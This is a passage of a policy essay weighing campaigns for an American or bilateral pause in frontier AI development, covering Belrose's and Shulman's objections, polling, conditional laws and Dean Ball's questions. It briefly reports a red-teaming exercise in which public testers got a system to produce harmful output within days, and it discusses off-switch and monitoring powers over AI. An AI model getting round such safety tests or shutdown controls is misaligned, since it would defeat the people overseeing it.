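The first of Nora Belrose's two arguments was that a global pause is very unlikely, because each country could gain enormous economic and military benefits by staying out or cheating. She did not find the ban on chemical weapons encouraging, since advanced AI would be far more useful than those weapons. She therefore wanted people to judge a pause by the version that existing governments were most likely to adopt, which she expected to leave out some countries and not restrict work on better chips. If chips kept improving at the rate they did between 2006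 and 2021, a developer who resumed after ten years would get about 16 times as much computing power for the same money.

Belrose also argued that a global pause would do harm even if governments achieved one, because an authority strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny and safety researchers would have only weak models to study. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no capable models and, in her view, achieved very little. Her point about weak models has lost force since 2023, when the best models were at the level of GPT-4. If a pause began now, researchers could learn much more from the models they already have.

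Only the first argument is a form of the lead objection. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) disputes it, arguing that self-interest could bring countries to a moratorium as they come to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI. The benefits Belrose describes go to a country that can control its AI, so a government that expected to lose control would have a selfish reason to stop. The paper's evidence that governments are moving this way is fairly weak, because the steps it cites did not require anyone to give up a model. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration in 2023 that raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and ten countries and the European Union later agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

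Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, is more worried about timing. The closer the race is when AI becomes most dangerous, the less time the leading developers can spare for safety. An early American pause would use up that time before it was most valuable. For example, a four-month pause now would cut a six-month American lead to two months, and would put China a month ahead if the lead were only three months.

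A reader suggested ways Shulman could be wrong. China might get so far ahead that it had plenty of time to be careful, or it might feel less hurried and pause as well. It might also slow down because it had been copying American models and smuggling American chips. Shulman thought the last point was partly true, but that the gap would still close and that most of the slowing would come early, when it did the least good. A careful China with a large lead would reassure only people who fear uncontrolled AI much more than they fear Chinese power.

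Shulman supports international agreements and doesn't object to every one-sided gesture. He compares the situation to nuclear disarmament, where NATO could reduce its arsenal as a sign of good faith and still have enough weapons to deter an attack, but would be foolish to destroy them all and hope that Russia followed.

### How likely the joint pause has to be

Shulman advises campaigners to consider what happens if they fail, and to avoid intermediate goals that make success only slightly more likely but failure much worse. The payoffs from the earlier worked example can make this advice more precise.

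Suppose that a campaign raises the chance of a joint pause by *a* and the chance of a one-sided pause by *b*. A joint pause is worth 3, racing is worth 1, and halting alone is worth *h*. On average, the campaign then adds

2*a* − (1 − *h*)*b*.

A campaign for a joint pause does more good than harm if *a*/*b* is greater than (1 − *h*)/2, where *a* is the chance that it causes a joint pause, *b* is the chance that it causes a one-sided pause, and *h* is the value of halting alone. If *h* is 0, the campaign is worthwhile even if it is almost twice as likely to cause a one-sided pause as a joint one. If *h* is −5, the joint pause has to be more than three times as likely as the one-sided one, and if *h* is −50, it has to be about 26 times as likely.

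These figures treat a one-sided pause as a final result. If Congress repealed it after two months, the harm would be much smaller. If it persuaded China to join, as Karnofsky essentially hoped an American moratorium would, it would count towards *a*.

### What campaigns have backed

There is some evidence in Congress for the critics' prediction. To support a moratorium that applies only to America, the sponsors of the data centre bill cited the 2023 open letter. The letter's signatories do not necessarily support the bill, but the citation shows that a politician can use a general demand to promote a national law.

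PauseAI's earlier call for individual countries to act immediately also suggests that campaigning for a joint pause could produce a one-sided one. Campaigners who think an American pause would help on its own have little reason to oppose a bill that leaves out China.

Other campaigning has been for much milder laws. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute supported California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. The governor vetoed it. The bill would have slowed American companies a little, but it would not have required them to stop building better models. The institute, which had called for a worldwide pause, has so far come closest to success with this state safety bill, and Congress has not passed a one-sided pause.

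Local opposition to American data centres is the clearest case of a one-sided slowdown, because a county planning board can't make a building permit depend on what China does. Some opponents of AI also hope to make the work so disreputable that researchers and investors abandon it. That stigma might stop American companies faster than a law would, but nobody could delay it until Chinese companies faced the same stigma.

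### What voters think about falling behind

Most Americans support a pause when pollsters do not mention China. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults in summer 2025. It found that 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that could outperform people at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it. A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had a more moderate headline finding, that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

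Voters are more divided when the question mentions a risk to America's position. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were split on whether America should slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk. An earlier poll by America's New Majority Project asked voters how fast AI development should go, before and after raising the threat of Chinese leadership. The share who wanted it to go as fast as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, but 50% still wanted limits.

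*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a result more favourable to advocates. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, most preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China. But stricter rules are a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, and most voters in a 2025 survey by the same firm also wanted America to keep its lead and slow China down.

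Voters may care less about competing with China than politicians do. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

No pollster seems to have asked the same people about both a pause that China joined and one that it refused. The difference between their answers would show how much support a politician could expect to lose by proposing a pause that didn't depend on China joining. Existing polls suggest that a one-sided pause would start with substantial support and lose some of it once opponents brought up China. If so, making the pause conditional on China joining could help a bill pass as well as protect America's lead.

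### Making an American law wait for China

Campaigners could draft a bill that makes an American pause conditional on a Chinese one. For example, Congress could pass a limit on training runs that took effect only after the president certified that China had adopted an equivalent limit and was letting inspectors check it. The limit would lapse if the president withdrew the certification. More than a dozen American states have passed a similarly conditional law, under which they will give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of electoral votes have agreed to do the same.

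Much would depend on who decides whether China has met the condition. A president who opposed the pause could refuse to certify anything, and one who badly wanted it could accept weak evidence. Congress might reduce both risks by requiring a report from the intelligence agencies and a vote of its own.

The larger drawback is delay. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which countries began signing in 1996, takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. Nearly thirty years later it was still not in force, and neither America nor China had ratified it. A pause that depends on only one other country has a better chance of taking effect, but people who think the danger is a year or two away may find even that condition unacceptable.

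Campaigners could ask first for the means to pause, as the AI company employees did in "Pacing the Frontier". *The Closing Window* (2026) develops this idea, with the aim that governments keep the ability to restrict AI if they later decide the risks are unacceptable. The plan it examines relies on the monitored data centres and chip tracking in MIRI's draft agreement, which America could start setting up at home without stopping any training runs.

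Such measures are probably popular. In a 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with statements like that, and support for federal oversight in the same survey ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording, though it was a clear majority in every case.

The means to pause would also make a one-sided pause easier, because an American government that could see and control every large data centre in the country could more easily stop American companies, whether or not China paused too. Critics who worry about that should want Congress to attach the condition about China to the use of these powers as well.

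A campaign could also publicly oppose any bill that would pause AI development only in America. Shulman thinks campaigners should ask for an international agreement, with each government then regulating its own companies to comply. A campaign that opposed a friendly senator's bill would lose allies, and the senator could still quote the campaign's earlier statements. But opposing the bill would be better evidence of what the campaign wanted than another statement in favour of a treaty.

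### Dean Ball's questions about a bilateral pause

A pause that both sides began at the same time could still go wrong later. In March 2026, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, listed five questions he wished pause advocates would answer. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* quotes them in full. Several proposals offer at least partial answers, though mostly not in response to him.

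Ball first asks what AI developers would have to achieve for the pause to end, who would judge whether they had achieved it, and what would happen if only one government was satisfied. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight comparable cases, including nuclear, naval and environmental treaties. None specified conditions for ending once it had succeeded.

Finke suggests a five-year limit on the computation used to train a model. During that time, a new organisation would propose what developers must show before anyone raised the limit, and the governments would have to agree to those conditions. If they hadn't agreed after five years, the limit would end unless they agreed to extend it for two more years.

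Under this plan, a government that wanted to resume could refuse the extension. Neither country could keep the other in the pause against its will, but the pause might end before anyone had made AI safe. MIRI instead wants its agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. If ending it required both governments' consent, a government that benefited from the pause could keep saying that the danger remained. China might do so while it built up its chip industry, so the rules for ending a pause could affect the US lead.

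It would also be hard to choose a good test. Companies would work hard to pass it, whether or not their systems were safe. If the test was an absence of AI accidents, someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause one. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none could make it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

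Ball then asks whether America would need to stop investors from funding chip factories, data centres and laboratories in third countries, and whether it would have to revoke the passports of researchers who might work there. These questions are about losing the lead to a country other than China. If only America and China paused, a laboratory elsewhere with American money and scientists might eventually overtake both. China would want to prevent this as much as America would, which makes the problem easier than stopping China itself.

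Advocates mostly answer that governments should control the chips. MIRI's proposed export controls would mainly target countries outside the agreement and would also cover chipmaking machines. An investor could still fund a foreign laboratory, but the laboratory would have to use smuggled chips or those already in that country. Over a long pause, investment could also help build new chip factories, so some limits on it might be necessary. The US Treasury has banned certain American investments in Chinese AI and chip companies since January 2025.

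Revoking passports would not stop researchers from working for foreign laboratories, because, as Belrose noted, they could do so from home. Restricting the work itself would make more sense. Since October 2022, American rules have required Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, and the government has not needed to confiscate passports to apply them.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concentrates on protecting the algorithms and data that researchers could take abroad. It also recommends preventing the development and spread of AI that could do the restricted research itself. If such AI existed, keeping scientists at home would achieve much less, since a stolen copy could do much of their work abroad.

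Ball also asks whether every country able to host large data centres would have to join. PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign. Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries, and expects them to press others to join. If an outsider threatened to catch up, a member could leave with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members that saw one going up would have time to respond. This would work only if they noticed as soon as building began. MIRI acknowledges that countries outside its proposed agreement could make the agreement fail, and that it is hard to predict how well its safeguards would work.

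Ball also asks how a democracy should feel about controls on money and travel that are common in autocracies. This is a separate objection to a mutual pause, because the controls would restrict people's freedom even if no other country gained on America. Belrose's fear of a global tyranny is a more extreme version of this objection. MIRI's newer draft partly addresses that fear by replacing the earlier treaty's powerful central authority with a coordinating body and leaving most of the checking to its members.

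Under the draft, officials would still interview scientists about their research. At first the interviews would affect only a small profession, and the limit of 16 advanced chips outside monitored sites would affect few private owners. But as training methods improve, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. *The Closing Window* adds that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, governments would also have to monitor any small cluster that could run them. Ball's concern about autocratic methods is therefore much more serious for a pause that lasts decades, or starts after such models have spread, than for a short one that starts before anyone has built them.
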